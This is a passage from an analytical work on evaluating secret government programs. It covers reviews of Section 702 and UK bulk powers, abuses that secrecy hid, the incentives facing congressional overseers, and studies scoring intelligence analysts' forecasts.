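The Board published its first review of Section 702 in July 2014, six months after it rejected the phone records program. It had similar access and examined many of the same 54 cases, but this time all five members agreed that the Section 702 program had been valuable. In about 30 cases, information from Section 702 had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In about 20 more, it had helped an existing investigation.

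The case of Najibullah Zazi shows what such a file can contain. In 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to read the email of a suspected al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote urgently asking for advice on making explosives. The NSA's tip started the investigation. The FBI traced the message to Zazi in Colorado and found that he was planning to bomb the New York subway. The message was clearly important, but the government may not have needed the whole of Section 702 to get it. Journalists later reported that British police had found the Pakistani address earlier, so an ordinary court order for that one account might have been enough.

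The two verdicts make the Board more believable because they show that its members could tell one program from another. A panel that always praised or always condemned the agencies would have given Congress no useful information.

Britain had a similar review in 2016, while Parliament was debating the bill that became that year's Investigatory Powers Act. The bill covered four "bulk" powers, which let agencies collect large amounts of data, mostly about people of no interest to them. The agencies could intercept communications, acquire records of calls and messages, hack into equipment on a large scale, and hold large sets of personal data. Ministers said these powers were essential, and the opposition Labour Party wanted somebody to check that claim.

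The government appointed David Anderson, a senior barrister who was already the independent reviewer of terrorism laws. For his team, he chose a technical expert who had worked at GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA), a former police intelligence chief, and a barrister who had represented people shut out of secret hearings. All had security clearance.

The *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) explains how Anderson's team tested the agencies' examples. The agencies supplied about 60 case studies. The team read internal documents behind them, some written at the time, and questioned the officers. For each power, the team asked whether the agency could have got the same result another way, such as by targeting one person's communications or recruiting an informer. The team's technical expert could judge whether an alternative was realistic, and its former police officer knew what an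 ordinary investigation could do.

Anderson found that three of the powers had a proven operational case. Sometimes there was no other method, and the alternatives that did exist would often have been slower, more expensive, more dangerous or less effective. He called the case for bulk hacking distinct but not yet proven, since the agencies had little experience of it to show him. The government accepted his one recommendation, which was to set up a panel of experts to advise on changing technology.

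The agencies chose the review's case studies, so the team could learn whether the powers had sometimes been useful, but learned much less about how often they had been useless. Anderson assessed only whether the powers worked, and left Parliament to decide whether they were worth the intrusion.

He considered whether the American finding on phone records undermined the British power to acquire similar data. He accepted the finding but pointed out that the programs differed. The NSA had kept its records for five years, compared with 12 months in Britain. It had also searched from only about 300 seed numbers, whereas MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015. Such heavy use makes it less likely that officers were keeping the data merely in case they needed it one day, though it doesn't prove that the power prevents attacks.

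### What Congress heard in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect the messages Americans send to those targets. The FBI can then search the database for a particular American without a warrant. Most members of Congress accepted that the program was useful but argued about whether agents should need a judge's approval for those searches.

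Supporters could cite a new official review, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The Board's staff wrote it in the Board's name when the Board had only one member, and concluded that the country was safer with the program than without it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called this a strong case for renewal. The table lists the main evidence of the program's value.

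| Evidence offered | What it counts | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief, 2025 | Articles containing any Section 702 information from the NSA | Nothing, because the briefs are secret |
| 24% of NSA intelligence reports, 2025 | Reports to which Section 702 contributed | Nothing |
| 70% of CIA successes against the spread of advanced weapons, and 90% of successful synthetic drug seizures | Successes, as the CIA's director described them to Congress | That he made the statement |
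| An attack on a concert in Europe | One plot | The arrests, but not where the tip came from |
| The return of several hostages | People freed after negotiations | The releases, but not what the negotiators knew |
| Chinese hackers at an American transportation hub | One intrusion | Very little, since the FBI didn't name the hub |

The Daily Brief figure got the most attention, but it measures how widely analysts used the program, not what difference it made. If 24 percent of NSA reports contain Section 702 information, and an article draws on four reports picked at random, the chance that at least one contains some is 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67 percent. Analysts don't pick their sources at random, and some articles may depend entirely on one intercepted message. But the Daily Brief figure could be near 63 percent even if the program were no more useful than the NSA's other sources.

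The wording of the CIA figures also matters. The staff wrote in one place that Section 702 information "was responsible for" 90 percent of the successful drug seizures, and in another that it had supported them. Ending the program would have let those drugs through if the information was responsible for the seizures, but if it only supported them, other information might have been enough. The CIA also reported only the share of its successes that used the information, so nobody could see how many operations used it and failed.

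Most of the individual examples came from the agencies. The staff's notes cite "vignettes" from the director of national intelligence, letters and calls with officials, and a page on the FBI's website. It is reasonable to start from such material, as Anderson did, but he explained how his team had tested it. The public version of the American review gives far less detail about whether anyone looked for alternatives, though Congress and the White House received a longer classified version.

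Searches for Americans offered a better test. According to FBI statistics in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), their number fell about 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. If most of the earlier searches had been important, the FBI should have missed many threats after the drop. The Board's staff warned that agents might now be avoiding useful searches for fear of extra paperwork and punishment for mistakes, but the staff published examples of searches that had helped, not of missed threats. The lack of such examples fits the critics' view that most of the old searches were unnecessary, but it may also be that nobody has noticed the missed threats yet.

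Even the fall in numbers is uncertain. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, describes press reports of a secret ruling by the court that supervises the program. The court had objected that personnel were using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The FBI's director told Congress that more than 99 percent of its searches followed the rules, but a search that nobody logged would appear in neither the total nor the error rate. The law required the government to release a version of the ruling by mid-September. Almost two weeks after that deadline, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had not done so.

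Critics also questioned the review itself. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties lawyers who said that one member's views were no substitute for a full Board's. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules that a full Board adopted in 2024. Senator Ron Wyden can read the secret material as a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In a statement on the report (2026), he said it left out a secret interpretation of the law that affects Americans' privacy, although the Board had covered the subject in a classified annex in 2023. Outsiders without that access could not tell how much the omission mattered.

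### A lapse that tested nothing

Congress briefly extended the program twice in April. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported that the second extension, for 45 days, came after a reform deal failed. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a longer renewal, and the House then rejected a three-week extension 218 to 198. The law expired on June 12.

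The evidence about foiled plots seems to have had little to do with how Congress handled renewing the spy law. House Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans voted no because the bill didn't require a warrant, according to Locke Step's commentary newsletter, *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Senate Democrats had thought they were close to a renewal until Trump paused another nomination, according to Sledge's *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (2026). By mid-July, the subject had lost its urgency in Congress, as Roll Call noted in *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

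If the lapse had stopped the program, the other agencies might have suddenly lost warnings or noticed nothing, and either result would have been evidence about the program's value. But the court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law lets collection continue until that approval expires, probably on March 17, 2027. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced what the agencies collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He wanted a quick renewal in case communications companies began refusing to comply.

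Clayton and two other senior officials also wrote to Congress that delay would put lives at risk. By early December 2026, Congress still had not decided whether to renew the law as part of the annual defense bill, or whether the law should require a warrant.

### "Contributed to" and "would have failed without"

An agency can truthfully say that a program contributed to a success if investigators used anything from it, so it can credit several programs with the same success. Suppose five programs each supply something in the same ten cases. The agency can credit each program with ten successes, and a committee that reviews all five will be told of 50. If any four of the programs would have been enough in every case, the committee could close any one of them without losing any of the ten successes.

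The stricter test, whether the case would have failed without the program, can understate a program's value. Suppose two programs each catch 80 percent of plots, independently of each other. Together they catch 96 percent, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. A reviewer who asks what each adds to the other will credit each with only 16 percentage points. If the committee then closes both because neither seems to add much, it loses all 96. Brand's longer view makes most sense for such a backup program, though she would still need some evidence that the other source might fail.

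Reviewers can't rerun an investigation without one of its sources, so the Board and the Senate staff asked whether anyone in the government already had the information when the source provided it. Reviewers can often answer this from dates and documents. Those records are less useful for judging whether the FBI would have found a suspect a month later, and they can't establish whether a plot would have succeeded.

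A claim of necessity is also easier to refute than to confirm. One earlier memo with the same information is enough to show that a program wasn't needed for a case. To show that it was needed, a reviewer has to rule out every other way of reaching the same result, including some that nobody tried. Anderson's favorable findings therefore depend more on his team's judgment than the Board's unfavorable finding on phone records does. His findings may still be right, but the choice of reviewers matters more.

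### How a program comes up for review

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001. Congress twice postponed Section 215's expiration while the program was running, but the public could not tell from the law's wording that the government was using it to collect almost everyone's records. The Board had chosen Section 702 as a priority before Snowden's leak. Medine recounts that it took up the phone records after the leak, when 13 senators and the president asked for a review.

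The Senate's interrogation study also began with press coverage, after *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee's staff read the written records of what the tapes had shown, and the committee was disturbed enough to order a full study in 2009. Anderson's review happened because the opposition had some power over a bill the government wanted. The reviews of 2020 and 2026 came just before laws were due to expire.

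These reviews are a poor sample of secret work, because leakers tend to expose programs that shock them and legislators put expiration dates on powers they already distrust. People outside the agency might never check the successes of a program that has permanent legal authority and no leaker. Agencies also know when a law will expire, so they have time to collect their best examples. To learn how often claims of success are true, a legislature would have to pick some programs at random and choose the cases itself.

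## Failures and abuses that secrecy hid, and why overseers missed them

Agencies announce their successes, so reviewers know which claims to check, but they seldom announce their failures. An overseer who has never heard of a failed or illegal program can't ask for its file. Most of what outsiders know about such programs comes from defectors, leakers, lawsuits, unhappy employees and chance discoveries.

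### Six American cases

| Hidden fact | Hidden from | How long | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the CIA's informers in Cuba worked for Cuba | The CIA, and the officials it advised | More than 20 years | A Cuban intelligence officer defected in 1987 |
| Some CIA reports came from sources that the CIA knew or suspected Moscow controlled | Presidents and defense officials | About 8 years | The CIA's inspector general investigated after a traitor's arrest in 1994 |
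| The Navy's secret A-12 attack plane was late and over budget | The defense secretary and Congress | Months | The builders admitted it in 1990 |
| A crashed bomber had lacked required safety equipment | The victims' widows and the courts | About 50 years | A victim's daughter found the accident report in 2000 |
| The FBI was secretly disrupting lawful political groups | The public and most of Congress | About 15 years | Burglars stole FBI files in 1971, and the Senate's Church Committee later investigated |
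| A Commerce Department security unit was acting as a police force without legal authority | Congress and the public | About 15 years | Employees complained, and Senate staff and reporters followed up |

In the Cuban case, the CIA was the principal. It had recruited several dozen Cubans and had no good way to check what they reported, though some had passed lie detector tests. In the Soviet case, CIA officers had doubts about their sources but passed the reports on without a warning.

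The A-12 plane shows how quickly a senior official can lose track of a secret program. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress in April 1990 that the program was on course. About five weeks later, the two companies building the plane told the Navy that they could not meet the schedule or the agreed price. Cheney canceled the program the following January.

None of these cases first came to light through an overseer's routine check. This doesn't show that routine checks never work, because people remember the cases that make good stories.

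### The accident report that the judges didn't read

In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security. A trial judge offered to read the report in private and decide what had to stay secret. When the government refused, he ruled for the widows.

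The Supreme Court overturned the trial judge's ruling in 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*. The justices accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The widows then settled for less than the judge had awarded. The decision became the main precedent for the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from courts.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through an internet search. It contained very little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields to prevent engine fires, though its own orders required them.

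The families asked the courts to reopen the case, and in 2005 an appeals court refused. It reasoned that the government's original claim might have covered the workings of the bomber as well as the equipment on board. A Soviet engineer may have learned something from the report, but the Air Force would have made the same claim whether it was protecting secrets or avoiding embarrassment, and the justices could not tell which without reading the report. Access was enough to reveal the hidden result because no one had to work out what would have happened otherwise.

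### The Commerce Department's investigators

The Department of Commerce promotes trade, runs the census and forecasts the weather. In 2006 its security office set up a unit, later called the Investigations and Threat Management Service, which usually had about a dozen staff. The U.S. Marshals Service, a federal police force, deputized them to carry guns and make arrests while protecting the commerce secretary and the department's "critical assets". The unit's leaders treated that phrase as permission to investigate crimes from money laundering to espionage. No law gave them such broad powers, and the Marshals Service later said it hadn't either.

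The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) states that the unit had about 1,945 open cases when the review began but classed only 54 of them as full investigations. At most 15 percent of the open cases had any activity after the start of 2020. The reviewers found only two investigations in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges.

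Hundreds of cases began with a letter to the secretary that contained no apparent threat. An investigator would run the writer's name through databases, often find nothing, and leave the case open. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that one letter came from elementary school children who wanted the government to protect a type of whale.

Clifton Dyer, a supervisor in the unit, wrote in 2020 that there was no reason for 90 percent of the cases to be open. He suspected that senior officials wanted a high number to make the unit look capable. Someone who saw only that number might have thought the department was in great danger. The department used the backlog to ask Congress for more money. It said the unit had 31 matters that were or could be high risk, and enough staff to investigate only six fully.

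The unit did serious harm to some of the people it investigated. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, its agents picked locks, searched offices in masks and gloves, and looked through email for links to China, concentrating on divisions with many Asian American employees. Sherry Chen, a government flood expert, was arrested in 2014 after the unit investigated her as a possible spy. Prosecutors later dropped all the charges, and she settled a lawsuit against the department in 2022.

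The unit also accused the entire staff of the office that handled the department's contacts with intelligence agencies. Those employees spent months in conference rooms with no work to do, while the department paid them about $1.2 million in total. Prosecutors declined all three cases the unit referred to them.

Several overseers saw part of the problem. In 2017 the Marshals Service complained to the department's inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse and reports to both the department and Congress. The inspector general's staff found the complaint mostly unsubstantiated. After further questions in 2019, they recommended little more than deleting the word "counterintelligence" from descriptions of the unit. Federal prosecutors regularly turned down the unit's cases, but it kept opening new ones.

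Congress approved budgets that described the unit as a counterintelligence operation. But most of the unit's money came from an internal fund that legislators examined less closely than ordinary spending. The unit also classified documents unnecessarily, which kept them from defendants and from people who requested them under freedom of information law.

Employees finally exposed the unit. A complaint in June 2019 led to another inspector general's inquiry, and the results reached the department in March 2021. Eight days later, the department suspended the unit's criminal investigations. Senate staff had begun their own inquiry that February, before *The Washington Post* published the story in May, and eventually heard from more than two dozen whistleblowers. In September the department's reviewers recommended closing the unit.

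These dates contradict Otterson's claim, in *On Principal-Agent Problems, Rogue Agencies and Systemic Government Failure* (2024), that effective action came only after the *Post*'s article. He argues more convincingly that the unit's incentives rewarded agents for successes they reported themselves, and that nobody randomly audited the work that was hard to verify. Outsiders could see whether prosecutors accepted a case and what happened in court. When those cases kept failing, he argues, the unit put more effort into covert searches and pressuring employees to leave, which outsiders could not easily see.

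Otterson relies heavily on the Senate report, but the department's own reviewers reached milder conclusions about the spying. They found no evidence that the unit had used counterintelligence powers, and thought it often called ordinary security checks "counterintelligence". But they had not finished reading the unit's classified files.

### Share prices and secret coups

Government secrets can also reach people who can profit from them. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) looked for signs of this in the stock market. During the Cold War, the CIA tried to overthrow several governments that had seized the property of foreign companies. When a coup succeeded, the companies got their property back, so anyone who knew about the plan had a reason to buy shares in those companies.

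The study covers Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. From declassified timelines, the researchers identified 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an attempt to remove the government. They then measured the effect on share prices as follows:

1. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the wider market.
2. They measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the four days beginning with each secret event.
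3. They reversed the sign for events that made a coup less likely.
4. They adjusted for how much each company had lost, so that the result applied to a company whose entire value the government had seized.

Shares in such a company would have gained 9.4 percent in four days and more than 13 percent in 16. The average company in the study had lost property worth 17.9 percent of its value, which implies a gain of about 1.6 percent in four days. For the successful coups, the secret decisions together raised share prices about three times as much as the coups themselves did, so most of the gain came before newspapers could report the coup.

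With only 22 events, luck could seriously affect the result. If the secret events had no effect, about 11 of the returns should have been above the company's usual median, but 18 were. The chance of getting at least 18 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.2 percent. A more cautious simulation by Dube and colleagues gave a probability of 0.35 percent.

Public news does not seem to explain the price changes. When the researchers dropped every day on which *The New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, the estimated gain rose to 12.5 percent. Shares in similar companies that had lost nothing did not rise. The affected shares had not been climbing beforehand, and the effect disappeared when the researchers moved the dates forward or back by 5 to 40 days. When officials called off a coup, a fully exposed company's shares fell by 11.7 percent.

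The results were clear in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo, small and statistically insignificant in Chile, and close to zero in Cuba. Newspapers had reported so much about American plans against Cuba that traders may have learned nothing new from a secret approval. They may also have expected the invasion to fail.

The most plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that people who knew about the plans bought shares or tipped off others who did. Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, but they describe close links between officials and companies. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA when it overthrew Guatemala's government, had been on the board of United Fruit, the company that stood to gain. Information could have reached traders through such links, but they are not evidence that Dulles or anyone else passed it on.

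A stock market regulator looks for unusual trades shortly before important news. To notice these trades, it would have needed the dates of secret decisions, which the government didn't release until decades later. The secrecy therefore seems to have kept the decisions from people who could have investigated the trades, while some traders still learned of them and profited.

A recent prosecution concerns a similar trade, but on a website where people bet on events. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier who allegedly helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he placed 13 bets in the week before the raid and made about $410,000. They announced the charges less than four months later, though an indictment does not establish guilt.

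### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an influential paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways that legislators supervise agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In a "fire alarm" system, they make rules that help citizens and interest groups discover problems and complain, and they step in when someone complains.

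McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reasons to prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over routinely searching for problems ("police patrols"), and that observers who see few patrols wrongly conclude that it is neglecting its job. Patrols take time even when nothing is wrong. Responding to a complaint takes less time and earns the gratitude of the person who made it.

Suppose a government runs 1,000 programs, 10 of which involve serious abuse, and a committee has time to examine 20 programs a year. If the committee chooses programs at random, it will find one abuse every five years on average. If half the abuses produce a complaint that the committee can check, it will find five without any random checks.

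Secrecy removes most of the ways overseers learn of failures and abuses. Someone whose letters a spy agency has opened may never find out. Ross (2018), in *At a Crossroads, Part II*, points out that other congressional committees get help from watchdog groups, lobbyists, journalists and ordinary citizens, whereas almost nobody outside government can see what intelligence agencies do. He calls the intelligence committees the "last line of defense".

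That leaves employees, who often know about abuses but have a lot to lose by reporting them. An intelligence officer who loses a security clearance can't do the job, and one who tells a reporter may go to prison. At the Commerce Department, agents who questioned the unit's powers became targets of its investigations. Fire alarms also work only if somebody responds. Employees and the Marshals Service raised the alarm about the unit years before anyone stopped it.

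### Why legislators seldom patrol

When complaints stop, a committee has to patrol for problems itself, but its members gain little by doing so. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, blames elections for much of this. Voters care less about foreign affairs than about domestic policy, and even less about intelligence. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers can reward or punish him. No state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence, and a legislator who does excellent work on a secret program can't tell voters about it.

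Few legislators arrive with any knowledge of intelligence work. Of the 535 members of Congress who took office in 2009, only two had worked for an intelligence agency, while at least a third of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. One former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee estimated that learning the basics took half of the eight years a member could serve on the committee. The Senate abolished that limit in 2005, but the House kept its own.

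In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the committee that handled foreign affairs held 104. Between 1985 and 2005, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, while the Foreign Relations Committee considered 118. These figures fit Zegart's argument, but they measure activity, not results. One careful hearing can reveal more than ten routine ones, and Zegart acknowledges that the committees do much of their work in phone calls and emails that nobody counts.

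The committees also have few staff for their workload. According to Ross, they had about as many in 2018 as in 1987, although the government had created five more intelligence agencies. The House committee's budget was $3.8 million, or about $1 for every $18,000 the agencies spent. Access rules often limited the number of staff who could examine a particular program to fewer than ten.

### More overseers and more secrecy

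Politicians often respond to a scandal by creating another oversight body. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson, 2017) argues that this makes supervision worse, because each overseer can leave the work to the others, and an agency can take its request to whichever one seems most likely to approve it.

A simple game shows how the first problem can arise. Suppose each overseer gains 2 units if anyone investigates a program, but loses 1 unit by investigating it personally. A lone overseer will always investigate. If there are two, and neither knows what the other will do, the balanced outcome is for each to investigate half the time, so in a quarter of cases nobody does. With five overseers, each investigates only about 16 percent of the time, and nobody does in about 42 percent of cases.

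The overseers could avoid this by agreeing on who checks what, but that is harder when secrecy rules forbid them to tell each other which programs they know about.

Gibson uses the CIA's interrogation program as an example because the White House, Congress and the Justice Department were all supposed to oversee it. The Senate committee's Republican minority denied that the CIA had actively misled them. If the Republicans were right, the overseers may have known enough about the program and accepted it, in which case having fewer of them wouldn't have helped.

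The Commerce Department case also supports both sides. The Marshals Service, the inspector general, prosecutors and Congress each had some of the evidence, and for years none of them stopped the unit. But when one overseer didn't act, employees could complain to another. If there had been only one overseer and it had dismissed the complaint in 2017, the matter might have ended there.

Lester (2015) argues in *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* that stronger oversight has made American intelligence more secret, because the oversight bodies together reinforce the agencies' internal security system. For example, once a committee has approved a program behind closed doors, officials can cite its approval as a reason not to tell the public more. The committee's members also have to keep the secret, even if they have done their work well.

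### Overseers who found faults

Other cases show that cleared overseers can find serious problems. The CIA's inspector general uncovered the tainted Soviet reports, even though they embarrassed his own agency. The CIA also helped Peru's air force intercept suspected drug planes, and in 2001 the Peruvians shot down a plane carrying American missionaries, killing a woman and her baby. In 2008 a later inspector general reported that crews in the program had repeatedly skipped required warnings, and that CIA officers had kept this from Congress and the Justice Department.

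Investigating an agency can put the overseer at risk. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered a review of the inspector general's office after its investigations had angered some of the agency's officers. Members of Congress objected that the review could threaten the office's independence.

Congressional oversight has also been better at some times than at others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, an essay by a former deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praises the committee's work in the late 1980s. Its chairman, David Boren, and vice chairman, William Cohen, came from different parties but ran it without partisanship. They hired about 30 staff for their expertise, many of them former intelligence officers. According to the essay, later chairmen hired for political loyalty, and the committee became much less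 effective.

This account makes it doubtful that oversight must fail when electoral rewards are weak, since Boren and Cohen faced the same voters as their successors. But someone who helped run the committee wrote the essay, and some of its claims go well beyond the evidence, such as the claim that Boren's committee would probably have detected the September 11 plot.

The essay also reports that when the committees strongly object to a planned covert action, the government almost always drops it or changes it substantially. Zegart notes that officials may abandon an idea for fear of having to defend it at a hearing. If so, the best oversight leaves hardly any public trace. Judging it requires knowing what the agency would have done without the committee, and overseers lack that counterfactual just as the agencies lack theirs.

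### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reviews had tested the agencies' claims about surveillance. That left one member, and the Board needs three for a quorum. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were illegal, but an appeals court let them stand while the case continued. The Board still had one member when its staff reported on Section 702 in 2026.

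Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January, including those at the Defense and State departments. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 another judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not order the government to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

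Intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing through legal channels depend on inspectors general. Under a 1998 law, an employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get instructions from the agency head on how to do so securely. The agency head may be the person the complaint is about, which is another form of the gatekeeper problem.

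In 2019 a complaint reached Congress by this route, after a delay. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint, about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees it existed, and they obtained it within weeks. It led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed the inspector general in 2020.

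*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had still not reached Congress about eight months after an employee filed it. The inspector general's office had judged the allegations not credible, and Gabbard's office called them baseless. Even if they were right, Congress could not judge the allegations for itself during those months.

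These events make it less reassuring when overseers report nothing wrong, though they don't show that agencies are now committing more abuses. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a program involves serious abuse, and an inspector would find it 60 percent of the time. If she reports nothing, the chance of abuse falls to about 15 percent. If a loss of staff or independence means she would find it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 26 percent.

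### Counting what nobody has found

Exposed cases can't show how common hidden failure and abuse are. Six known cases of serious abuse imply about 12 in total if half eventually come to light, but about 120 if only 5 percent do. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies a lot. A program with hundreds of staff and angry victims is more likely to be exposed than a quiet mistake by two officers. Exposure also depends on other people's motives. Cuba put some of its double agents on television after the defection, whereas a government that is still fooling the CIA has good reason to keep quiet.

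Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method could in principle work for abuses. Suppose inspectors find 20 cases, journalists find 15, and five appear on both lists. Since the inspectors found a third of the journalists' cases, they may have found about a third of all cases. That suggests a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 30 different cases, so about 30 would remain hidden.

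The method assumes that the two groups work independently and that every abuse is equally easy to find. But a news story may prompt an inspection, and both groups are likely to find the most obvious cases. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so it is better read as a rough minimum.

Even opening every archive would leave gaps, because some records no longer exist or are hard to find. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) examined the State Department's electronic messages from the 1970s. The text was missing for 22 percent of messages marked "Secret", compared with 6.5 percent of unclassified and lightly restricted ones. Many of the gaps date from 1975 and 1976, when Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was under growing criticism. Nobody has established whether someone removed the messages or a computer lost them. The National Archives holds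 many of them on microfilm.

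## Attempts to measure secret work from the inside

The reviews and exposures described so far mostly followed a leak, a complaint or an expiring law. An agency could instead be judged on a running record it keeps of its own performance. Agencies and researchers have tried scoring analysts' forecasts, testing guards and screeners with fake attacks, and counting the plots security services foiled.

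### How the Brier score works

The forecasting tournament described earlier used the Brier score. Studies of intelligence analysts usually calculate it more simply, by taking the probability an analyst gave to an event, subtracting 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squaring the result.

Suppose an analyst gives an election a 90 percent chance of being held on time, and it is. That forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. She also gives a coup a 30 percent chance, and the coup happens, which scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Her average is 0.25. Lower scores are better, and she would have got the same average by answering 50 percent both times. On yes-or-no questions, this version of the score is half what the tournament's version would give.

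The score rewards honesty. If the analyst thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 percent to sound more decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011. Unusually, their division gave each forecast a numerical probability in its internal drafts, such as 1 in 10 for an event it called very unlikely, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the division later determined whether the forecast events had happened.

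The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, about what they would have got by giving the correct answer a 73 percent chance every time. Giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.240.

The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called 75 percent likely happened roughly that often. The typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual frequency was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes could cut the gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts bolder, for example changing 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10. They warned other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction.

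Many judgments never received a score. About 16 percent of the plain forecasts used words too vague to turn into a number, such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numbered ones had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate. Treating the vague forecasts as 50 percent raised the average score to 0.097, and adding the unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090, but both scores are still good.

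Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, questioned how hard the forecasts had been. Almost all concerned the next year, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts had been nearly certain and right. Experts had rated 55 percent of the questions as "harder", but only afterwards, when the answers may have seemed more obvious than they had been. Tetlock and Mellers gave the example of asking whether Chinese and Japanese forces would have a fatal clash by a certain date. If the date passes without a clash, the question looks easy, even if the two sides came very close to shooting.

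In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) then examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. These forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate but too cautious, and the researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained the result. This makes luck a poor explanation for the first study's accuracy, but it doesn't show that other agencies forecast equally well.

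### American reports and a prediction market

American analysts look much less accurate in Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). They compared 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff used points to bet on future events. The market price served as its forecast. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied for a total of 99 events.

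The market's forecasts were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and the reports' forecasts by 42. But readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points.

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued that the readers may have confused the reports' views with their own. They had written down personal forecasts before reading, and these closely resembled what they later found in the reports. The personal forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, though each reader had made them alone. Mandel therefore doubted that the study had shown any advantage from pooling opinions.

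In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events will usually resemble each other, just as any two forecasts of Toronto's temperature will be higher for July than for January. They also compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, and estimated that bias explained only about 12 percent of the variation. They added that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them.

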